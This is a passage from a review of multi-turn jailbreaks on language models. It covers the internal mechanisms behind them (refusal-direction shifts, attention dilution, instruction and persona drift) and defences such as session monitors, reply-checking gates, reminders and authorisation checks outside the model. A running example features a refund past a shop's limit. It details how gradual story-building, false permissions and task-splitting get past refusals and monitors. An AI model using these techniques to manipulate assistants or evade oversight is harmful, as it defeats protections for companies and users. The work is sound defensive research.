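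The probes measure how the model internally represents its answer, not the request. After a gradual conversation, the model represents the same harmful answer as more harmless. Because the model has already begun to comply once it is producing the answer, this result is better evidence of why it doesn't stop partway than of why it starts.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two further tests of whether the model's own earlier replies influence it. In the first, they put the whole history into one user message, so nothing marked the earlier replies as the assistant's. The results were nearly identical, which suggests the content of those replies matters more than who wrote them. In the second, they prevented the final answer from drawing on the earlier replies. This raised the share of tokens labelled harmful in some conversations and barely changed it in others, where the user's messages probably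 had more influence.

The researchers changed the conversation history themselves, so the study does show that earlier turns change the hidden states. It shows only a correlation between those states and compliance, because the researchers didn't restore the original states to see whether the refusal returned. They also looked in depth only at successful attacks and had no neutral conversations of the same length for comparison. They acknowledge that the probes, which were trained on single exchanges, may have picked up some other difference between those and longer conversations.

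In a small test, *ALTSTEER* (2026) placed a harmless question on the same topic, and the model's answer, before an openly harmful request. An internal refusal signal appeared for 89.5% of requests, compared with 93.0% without the earlier turn. Related talk alone seems to change little when the last message states the harmful aim. Similarly, Crescendo's swear-word conversation stopped working when the last message named the word.

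Other attacks may produce a different internal pattern. The detector in *TrajGuard* (2026) relies on internal states that look harmless at the end of a jailbreak prompt and drift towards the harmful region as the model writes its answer.

### Attention to harmful words

A refusal might also fail because the model gives too little weight to the words that would normally trigger it. *Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Large Language Models via Attention Shifting* (Du, Mo and colleagues, 2025) examined this in 100 five-turn conversations with Llama 2 7B that moved gradually towards a harmful request. People judged 22 of the attacks successful and 78 unsuccessful. The researchers averaged, over all layers and heads, how much attention the tokens of the last reply gave to each earlier message. The final harmful message received less attention in the successful attacks, a difference very unlikely to be due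 to chance ($p < 0.000001$).

In one example, Du and colleagues sent the last message alone and then again after four earlier turns. With the earlier turns included, the share of attention on the word "heirloom" fell from 11% to 2% and on "heist" from 7% to 3%, and the model answered instead of refusing. They suggest that the model recognises a harmful request only when such words get enough attention.

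This is a correlation in one small, old model, and it has other possible explanations. Attention weights add up to 1, so any added text tends to reduce the share of every word in the last message. In the example, harmless words such as "family" and "gathering" lost attention too. The successful conversations may also have contained longer earlier answers, because refusals tend to be short. The researchers measured attention while the model was writing its last reply. A refusal often mentions what the model is refusing to do, so writing one may draw more attention to the harmful words. In that case, the refusal would cause the difference in attention.

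### The weakening hold of the system prompt

The shop's 30-day limit is in the system prompt, at the start of the context. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such instructions last. Two copies of a chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talked to each other for eight rounds. One might be told to answer in French and the other to sound joyful. At each round, the researchers replaced the real message with a test question, and a program scored how well the reply followed the instruction.

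In 200 conversations with Llama 2 70B, the tested copy followed its instruction less and less on average as the conversation went on, and began to follow the other copy's instruction. This loss of compliance is called *instruction drift*. GPT-3.5 also drifted within eight rounds. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Robinette and colleagues have since found that several model architectures comply less with instructions as conversations grow. The drop may level off, though. *Drift No More?* (2025) describes drift as a random process that settles around a stable level.

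Li, Liu and colleagues suspected that attention plays a role in drift. In Llama 2 7B, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly constant within each reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They claim only that this drop accompanies drift. Their plot shows a single attention head over 12 conversations, in a smaller model than the one in which they measured drift.

They also tried replacing the system prompt's share of attention $\pi$ with $\pi^k$, where $k$ lies between 0 and 1. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20%. Llama 2 70B then followed its instructions better but scored lower on a general knowledge test. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages also helped, and worked better late in the conversation. Extra attention to an instruction can therefore help the model follow it, but it might do so even if something other than a loss of attention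 had caused the drift.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the system prompt's trace in the hidden states instead. He gave small open models two different prompts followed by the same human-written text, so that any remaining difference between the states had to come from the prompts. The difference shrank roughly as

$$t^{-\alpha},$$

where $t$ is the number of tokens since the prompt and $\alpha$ was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models beyond the first layers. At $\alpha = 0.6$, doubling the distance leaves 66% of the trace, and a tenfold distance leaves 25%.

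Boosting attention to the prompt stopped or reversed this fading. In multi-turn conversations, the boost tended consistently to improve adherence to instructions. Xiang also warns that attention weights are a poor guide to how much information a token passes on, because some tokens, often the first one, receive a lot of attention but contribute little. This weakens the case for explaining either jailbreaks or drift by attention shares alone.

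If the assistant mentions the 30-day limit in several replies, however, the rule also appears in recent text, so the fading of the original instruction matters less. None of the instructions in the drift study was a safety rule, and a model's refusal to help with a bomb comes mainly from training, not the system prompt. So instruction drift is a better explanation for the kettle refund than for failures on dangerous requests.

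### Drifting away from the assistant character

Training also gives a model a default character, the helpful assistant, which can also weaken during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, such as analyst, ghost and trickster. They subtracted the average hidden state for the roles from the average for the default assistant. The difference is a direction, like the one for refusal, and a model's position along it shows how close the model is to its usual character.

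In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the assistant persona when the subject was coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The user's latest message predicted the model's position well but hardly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Subject matter therefore seems to matter more than length, at least for this measure. In the role-play study, too, most of the movement along the refusal direction that Li, Zhang and colleagues measured came in the first turn.

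Models tended to give more harmful answers when they were further from the assistant. Lu and colleagues assigned a role in the first turn, then asked a harmful question in the second. The model's position after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The role itself also mattered. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

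The movement is also reversible. While playing a criminal information broker, Qwen 3 32B consistently answered harmful questions. A series of ordinary requests for explanations then brought its state back to the assistant range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the runs.

To test for causation, the researchers raised any internal state that fell below a set floor along this direction. This cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their scores on four tests of ability. They also replayed several long conversations with the floor in place and the same user messages. In one, Llama had originally ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts, but in the replay it recognised the signs of distress. This is the best evidence so far that an internal shift contributes to failures late in a conversation. But it comes from a few chosen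 conversations, and the floor also changed the model's earlier replies, which may be why the last answer improved.

### Testing whether the shift causes the failure

A stronger test would leave the conversation untouched and change only the state at the final request. Researchers would measure how far the state lies along the refusal direction when the customer asks for the refund at once, and again after the build-up. They would then restore the original value in the long conversation:

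$$h' = h_{\text{long}} + \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}\cdot h_{\text{fresh}} - \hat{r}\cdot h_{\text{long}})$$

If the shift causes the failure, replacing the late value with the one from a fresh conversation should restore refusals, and putting the late value into a fresh conversation should make the assistant comply. Copying the whole state from the fresh conversation would prove little, because it would also change everything else that differed between the two conversations.

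It also matters how much of the build-up's effect the restoration undoes. If the assistant pays in 10% of fresh conversations, 60% of long ones, and 20% of long ones with the original value restored, the restoration has undone 40 of the 50 percentage points that the build-up added, or 80% of its effect. Changes of the same size in random directions should do much less. It is also essential to check that the assistant still answers permitted questions, because a large enough push along the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, such as a request to discuss yoga.

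Researchers already have most of the tools needed to study what changes inside a model as a conversation grows. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) copies a model's hidden states from a harmful prompt into a nearly identical harmless one to find where refusal arises. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the smallest set of internal changes that restores a refusal after a successful jailbreak. It needed six changes on average in a Llama chat model, while other methods usually failed even with 20.

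A signal that is active during jailbreaks doesn't necessarily cause them. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports that suppressing internal features that had been highly active in successful attacks didn't change the model's behaviour. It suggests that these features may not have been causes, or that other features may have compensated for them. Similarly, a probe could reliably detect a shift towards harmless states even if that shift doesn't cause the jailbreak.

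## Which defences work, and what do they cost ordinary users?

For an action such as a refund, the most dependable defence is a check outside the model, because nothing said in the chat can change the purchase date in the shop's records. When the reply itself is harmful, there is usually no record to check, so companies rely on training, reminders and monitors that watch the conversation. Monitors can catch attacks in which each message looks harmless on its own. But a monitor tuned on invented conversations may flag most real ones, and its false alarms hurt honest users.

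### What a monitor can see

In *SoK*, Li and colleagues distinguish monitors that read one turn, one session or several linked sessions. A *session-level monitor* judges the whole conversation, not only the latest message.

| Scope | What it can notice in the shop | What it can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | A plain request to refund a 45-day-old kettle | What "Go ahead, Sam" refers to |
| One session | The staff-training story and the request that relies on it | Whether the customer told a different story yesterday |
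| Linked sessions | Five chats in which one customer gives five different reasons | Whether two accounts belong to the same person |

A wider scope requires the company to keep more data. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) studied hateful picture stories in which each image looks harmless alone. It recommends that providers store the user's inputs in order and judge their accumulated meaning before generating the next image. A monitor built this way caught most of the hateful stories with very few false alarms, and could block a request before the image was generated. A platform that receives only the finished story has to check it afterwards, when people may already have seen it.

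### A running risk score

A simple session-level monitor gives each turn a risk $r_t$ between 0 and 1 and adds it to a running score that fades with time:

$$S_t = 0.8\,S_{t-1} + r_t$$

Suppose it raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches 0.9. The table compares an attack that becomes slightly more suspicious at each turn with a crime novelist's questions, which all carry the same modest risk.

| Turn | Attack, risk | Attack, score | Novelist, risk | Novelist, score |
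|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.97 (alarm) | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 5 | | | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| 6 | | | 0.25 | 0.92 (alarm) |

No turn in the attack has a risk above 0.4, so a monitor that looked for a single alarming message would probably miss it. The running score catches the attack at turn four, but it also flags the novelist at turn six, although nothing in that conversation has changed. With a constant risk $r$, the score climbs towards $5r$, so it will eventually flag anyone whose risk stays above 0.18.

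Raising the alarm level to 1.3 would keep the novelist from triggering it, since the novelist's score can never exceed 1.25. But if the attack continued at a risk of 0.4, the alarm would come at turn six instead of turn four, too late to stop a refund paid at turn four.

Averaging the risks wouldn't solve the problem, because an average ignores their order. The attack's four turns average 0.31 whether the risk rises or falls. In reverse order, the running score would end at 0.87 and raise no alarm, which makes sense for a conversation that is becoming less risky. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis that found averaging turn risks insufficient by construction. Its own design separately checks the user's intent, the context and the conversation's consistency before the model answers, then checks the reply. Any of these four checks can block. Separate checks can catch different problems,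 but their mistakes add up. If each wrongly blocked a different 1% of honest requests, together they would block 4%.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and a monitor detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations. In a million conversations there are 100 attacks, of which it catches 90. It also flags 9,999 honest conversations. The share of alarms that are real is

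$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%.$$

If the monitor ended every flagged conversation, it would cut off about 111 honest users for each attacker it stopped. Sending the alarms to a slower check with the same error rates would leave 81 attacks and 100 honest conversations flagged, so about 45% of the remaining alarms would be real. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A crime novelist who sets off one check will probably set off the other, so the real gain would be smaller.

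Benchmark scores don't reflect this problem because benchmarks contain a far higher share of attacks than ordinary traffic does. Many report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of attacks detected). The monitor in this example would score 0.94 on a test with equal numbers of attacks and honest conversations, but only 0.018 on the million conversations above.

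### Monitors tested on whole conversations

Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), who work at the security company Zscaler, describe a monitor that condenses each turn into a short list of numbers, looks for patterns across turns, and returns to the detailed text when needed. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, they report an F1 of 0.9394 on 14,038 conversations. This was 0.07 higher than the F1 of Claude Opus 4.7, the best alternative they tested, and the monitor produced half as many false positives. The calculation above shows why a high F1 on a benchmark doesn't settle how well the monitor would work in a product.

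A detector trained on single messages does much worse. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) combined nine small detectors of this kind and tested them on 2,400 conversations, about half of them attacks. They reached an F1 of 0.704 when given the whole conversation, while flagging everything would score about 0.67. The software cut off conversations after 512 tokens, which may explain part of the poor result.

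Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tried to measure how risk builds up over a conversation. Their monitor tracked how far the conversation had moved from its opening subject, how much sensitive information the model had disclosed, and whether it was refusing less often. They tested the monitor on invented eight-turn conversations, half of them attacks and half harmless ones on matching topics. Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless conversation (0.5 for random guessing).

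A fixed weighting of the three signals reached an AUROC of only 0.598, and it flagged two thirds of the harmless conversations when set to catch 90% of the attacks. A small neural network trained on these signals and a few others reached 0.993. Its AUROC fell to 0.829 when another model reworded the conversations, so it had partly learned to recognise the original phrases. A version trained to ignore differences between types of attack scored 0.919 on both sets of conversations.

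Attackers won't limit themselves to the types of attack in a training set, so Mishra and colleagues trained this last version on four types and tested it on a fifth.

| Type of attack left out of training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Gradual pressure after a refusal | 1.000 |
| A harmful request among long harmless turns | 0.762 |
| An invented persona | 0.705 |
| Collecting personal details piece by piece | 0.511 |
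| Splitting a forbidden task into parts | 0.259 |

On split tasks, the monitor usually ranked harmless conversations as more dangerous than attacks. Its perfect score for gradual pressure may also be unreliable. The refusal signal depended on keywords and agreed with an established safety classifier on only 11.5% of 200 excerpts, so the network may have picked up stock refusal phrases in the invented dialogues. Mishra and colleagues do not claim that their monitor can handle unfamiliar attacks.

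### Invented conversations and real ones

Harmless test conversations can be just as misleading as test attacks. When Mishra and colleagues set the alarm level to catch 90% of their invented attacks, the monitor flagged every conversation in a sample of harmless ones that real ChatGPT users had shared. They then used 1,000 of these real conversations to choose a new level. At that level, the monitor flagged none of the 1,000 and still caught every invented attack. But they measured the false-alarm rate on the same conversations they had used to choose the level, so it is weak evidence of how often the monitor would flag new ones. The paper also reports two different false-alarm rates, 0% and 60%, for the same version of the network at the same alarm level.

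On 750 attacks that Mishra and colleagues describe as human-written, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.929, which means it was good at ranking attacks above harmless conversations. But a monitor that ranks conversations well can still miss most attacks if its alarm threshold is wrong. A closely related version caught only 20.7% of the same attacks with a threshold carried over from synthetic data.

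Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, found the same weakness in a different kind of detector. This detector computes how the protected model's parameters would have to change for the model to answer the user's message with "Sure". For harmful requests, these changes tend to point in a similar direction, and the detector measures how closely the change for a new message matches that direction. The researchers applied it to 537 human-written attacks, scoring one or more user messages at a time and keeping the highest score.

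With three messages at a time, the detector scored 0.98 against 183 harmless conversations written by an AI model, and 0.76 against 2,000 real ones. At one alarm threshold, it flagged 8.7% of the AI-written conversations and 90.9% of the real ones. The real sample contained some jailbreak templates, so not all of these alarms were false, but the detector still flagged too many conversations for a company to use it.

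More context didn't help either. On Llama 3.1 8B, scoring each message separately worked best (0.81), probably because harmless messages diluted the signal from harmful ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, every setting performed close to chance, and the full history did slightly better than single messages. The detector also failed against 149 successful Crescendo conversations, with an AUROC of 0.50 for single messages and 0.31 for three at a time. In these attacks, the harmful material appears mostly in the model's replies, which the detector doesn't read.

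### Checking the reply before the user sees it

Whether a conversation becomes dangerous can depend on how the model answers. If a customer asks for a late refund and the assistant declines, a monitor has nothing to block. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore built a monitor, TurnGate, that checks the model's candidate reply together with the whole conversation. TurnGate then either delivers the reply or replaces it with a refusal.

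The aim is to block at exactly one turn:

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{the dialogue, including the reply at turn } t, \text{ is enough to cause the harm}\}$$

If no turn meets the condition, $t^*$ is infinite and the monitor should never block. In the training objective, blocking after $t^*$ counts as a failure, and blocking before it carries a smaller penalty that can shrink as the block approaches $t^*$. Blocking a harmless conversation at any turn is a false alarm. In the kettle example, the monitor should let the assistant discuss late deliveries and goodwill, then stop the reply that issues the refund.

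Shen and colleagues trained TurnGate, a monitor, on 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless dialogues about chemistry and cybersecurity. The harmless dialogues used similar technical terms, so TurnGate couldn't tell the two apart by vocabulary alone. They report that it detected harmful aims substantially better than earlier monitors, with few wrongful refusals, and that this held for other subjects, attackers and target models. The attackers in their data spread a harmful task over several innocent-looking questions, so TurnGate may not recognise a false permission.

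Training such a monitor may not require rewards from later turns, which would make it simpler. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* compared training TurnGate with rewards from the rest of the conversation and with rewards from the current turn alone. Performance was nearly the same after the alarm level was adjusted. The monitor still took the earlier turns as input.

Anthropic made a similar change to its own filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes classifiers that read each reply in the context of the full conversation, because the previous system examined outputs in isolation, which attackers could exploit. A classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. If that were the false-alarm rate per conversation, the million conversations in the earlier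 example would produce about 500 false alarms instead of 9,999. With 90 attacks detected, about 15% of alarms would then be real. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give, though an attacker who needs only one answer has an easier task.

Some systems check a reply only after sending it. In *THRD* (2026), an evaluator's judgement of each sent reply counts towards the decision at the next turn. The user gets an answer sooner, and one slightly too helpful reply about late deliveries does little damage, but the check can't reverse a refund that the assistant has already paid.

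### Training on conversations

Developers can also train the model itself to recognise a harmful aim that develops over several turns. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) proposed this early on, using both example conversations and human preferences. The paper noted that this is difficult because a skilled attacker can split a request into questions that seem almost unrelated, and because developers train models to keep following instructions from turn to turn, which attackers can exploit.

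*MTSA* (2025) trained an attacking model alongside the target, so the target faced attacks adapted to its latest version. This should work better than training on a fixed set of old attacks. But a target that resists one attacking model may still fail against a person with a different approach, so a convincing test has to use attacks from outside the training process. Guo and colleagues' training on conflicting instructions made a model more robust against people who adapted their attacks, but that result concerns conflicts between commands and may not extend to a story that contains no command.

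Another option is to train a separate moderator that warns the model. Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, trained one on conversations annotated by people for hidden malicious intent. *SafeMT* (2026) applied the idea to models that read images as well as text. Across 17 such models, attacks succeeded more often as harmful dialogues grew longer. The SafeMT moderator looks for concealed intent and gives the model the relevant safety policy. On several open models, it reduced successful attacks more than existing guard models did. A company can add a moderator without retraining the model it protects, but the warning helps only if the model acts on it.

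Any of these training methods can produce a model that refuses whenever a conversation is long or touches on a sensitive subject. Matched harmless dialogues, like those used for TurnGate, are therefore as important as the attacks. For the shop, the training data should include conversations in which customers tell long stories about late deliveries and then ask for something the shop allows, such as an exchange.

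### Reminders and shorter histories

Repeating the rules takes far fewer resources than retraining. *TRACE* (2026) includes a reminder, written for conversations, that instructs the model to infer the user's goal from all turns, check whether a refused request has returned in a new form, and check whether fiction or claims of authority make the current request more dangerous than it looks. It also instructs the model not to refuse a request only because its topic is sensitive.

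Reminders reduce failures but can still leave many. Warnings around a many-shot prompt stopped nearly all the attacks, whereas the one-sentence reminder in the hospital study only about halved unsafe choices. For the shop, a reminder should state the rule and the purchase date just before the assistant replies, so that the assistant doesn't have to find the 30-day limit at the start of the conversation. The customer may already have persuaded it to accept a return on day 31 and then day 35, but day 45 is still 15 days over the limit.

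Deleting old turns is less promising. Attacks in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* often worked with about half of their messages removed, so deleting the oldest messages would probably stop only some attacks. It could even help an attacker by removing an early refusal, which makes later refusals more likely. A complete reset removes everything the customer has built up, including the story and the assistant's concessions. However, it forces honest customers to explain their problem again, and dishonest customers can also repeat their story.

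A company can get much of the benefit of a reset without interrupting the chat by making the sensitive decision in a separate context. The assistant talks to the customer, but another model or program makes the decision from only the order number, the purchase date and the shop's rule. It never receives the messages about the rent or the staff-training exercise, so they can't influence it. This design suits narrow decisions that depend on a few known facts, but it would work badly for a medical or legal question where the right answer depends on the details of the story.

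The shop also has to ensure that the history is genuine, which is easiest if it keeps the transcript on its own server. A shop that stores the transcript in the customer's browser can add a cryptographic signature and reject any transcript that has changed. The signature should cover the whole conversation, and the server should store the number of the latest turn so that it accepts only the current version.

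### Checks outside the model

A safe refund system lets the assistant request a refund but leaves the decision to a separate program. The program looks up the order, confirms that it belongs to the logged-in customer, and calculates how long ago it was placed. If the order is for a kettle bought 45 days ago, past the refund deadline, the program rejects the request, however persuasive the conversation was. The assistant should pass on only the order number, because if it could also supply the purchase date, a customer who got it to accept a false date would get past the check.

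A manager who wants to make an exception can approve it from their own account. This creates a record that the program can find, and a claim in the chat that someone approved the refund has no effect. Kwon's test with a reliable staff directory supports this approach.

These checks limit the actions a model can take, but not the text it can write. The shop can't look up whether someone asking about a poison is a novelist. A company can verify that someone works as a security tester and give that account wider access, but it can't verify what the person will do with the answer. The program also shouldn't rely on a model's summaries of earlier chats, because a summary can record a customer's claim as an approval.

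The defences therefore suit different devices:

| Device | Most suitable defence | Why it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative setup | A monitor that reads the conversation and the candidate reply | It can connect a vague last message to the story | Delay, and false alarms for people who write fiction |
| Manufactured urgency | A reminder to verify, with a person to contact | The assistant can offer quick help without granting the request | Staff have to be available |
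| False constraint | Authorisation records outside the chat, and a protected transcript | The customer's words can't create a permission | Honest users have to prove who they are |
| Normalising turns | The original rule restated before the decision | The assistant compares day 45 with day 30 and not with its last concession | Longer prompts and some unnecessary refusals |

No study has compared all these pairings. They follow from how each device works and from the separate experiments on each defence. When a program can check an action, external authorisation also protects against the other three devices, because the program does not use the conversation.

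### What honest users pay

The rate of wrongful refusals per message understates the problem in long conversations. If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless turns, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it interrupts a 20-turn conversation at least once is

$$1 - 0.995^{20} \approx 9.5\%.$$

In practice, mistaken refusals cluster, so most users would have no trouble, while crime writers and security staff would be refused repeatedly. An interruption at turn 20 is also more disruptive than one at the start, because the user may lose an hour of work.

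Whether a user can recover from a wrongful refusal also matters. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests this with conversations in which the first request sounds harmful but has a harmless purpose. In some, the user gradually explains that purpose, while in others the user only objects, rephrases the request or says something like "I see". A judge scores every reply for safety and for how much it helps with the harmless purpose. Comparing the two groups shows whether the explanation or mere persistence makes the model more helpful. A good model should become more helpful only in the first group, and its replies should stay safe in both, since an attacker can also write an explanation.

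A company can make false alarms less disruptive by starting with a mild response. Mishra and colleagues recommend that the system begin with a warning and a question about what the user wants, then require extra confirmation, then switch to a more cautious model, and end the session only if the risk persists. The novelist flagged at turn six would then have to answer a question about the scene but could keep writing. An attacker could answer it too, so for the most dangerous requests the monitor has to withhold the reply during the questioning.

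Users lose privacy whenever people review the alarms. In the example with a million conversations, staff would have to read 9,999 honest users' conversations to find 90 attacks. Some of those users will have been discussing an illness, a divorce or an unpublished book. Linking sessions makes this worse, because reviewers could then see months of one person's chats together. A shop needs very little of this data to handle refunds, since the order date and a record of earlier claims would reveal most abuse. A company has more reason to keep whole conversations if it runs a general-purpose model that might help someone build a weapon, but it can still limit how long it stores them and who may read them.

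Monitoring also takes time. In Mishra and colleagues' test on an ordinary processor, computing the signals for a new turn took 73 milliseconds in an eight-turn conversation and 1,743 milliseconds in a 128-turn one, because the software reprocessed the growing history each time. They estimate that having GPT-4o-mini read a whole transcript takes one to three seconds. A monitor like TurnGate adds a further wait because it checks the finished reply, so the user can't start reading while the model is still writing. A few seconds hardly matter when someone is requesting a refund. In a spoken conversation, a three-second silence before every answer would make the assistant unpleasant to use, so a company might hold back only the replies that a faster check finds suspicious.
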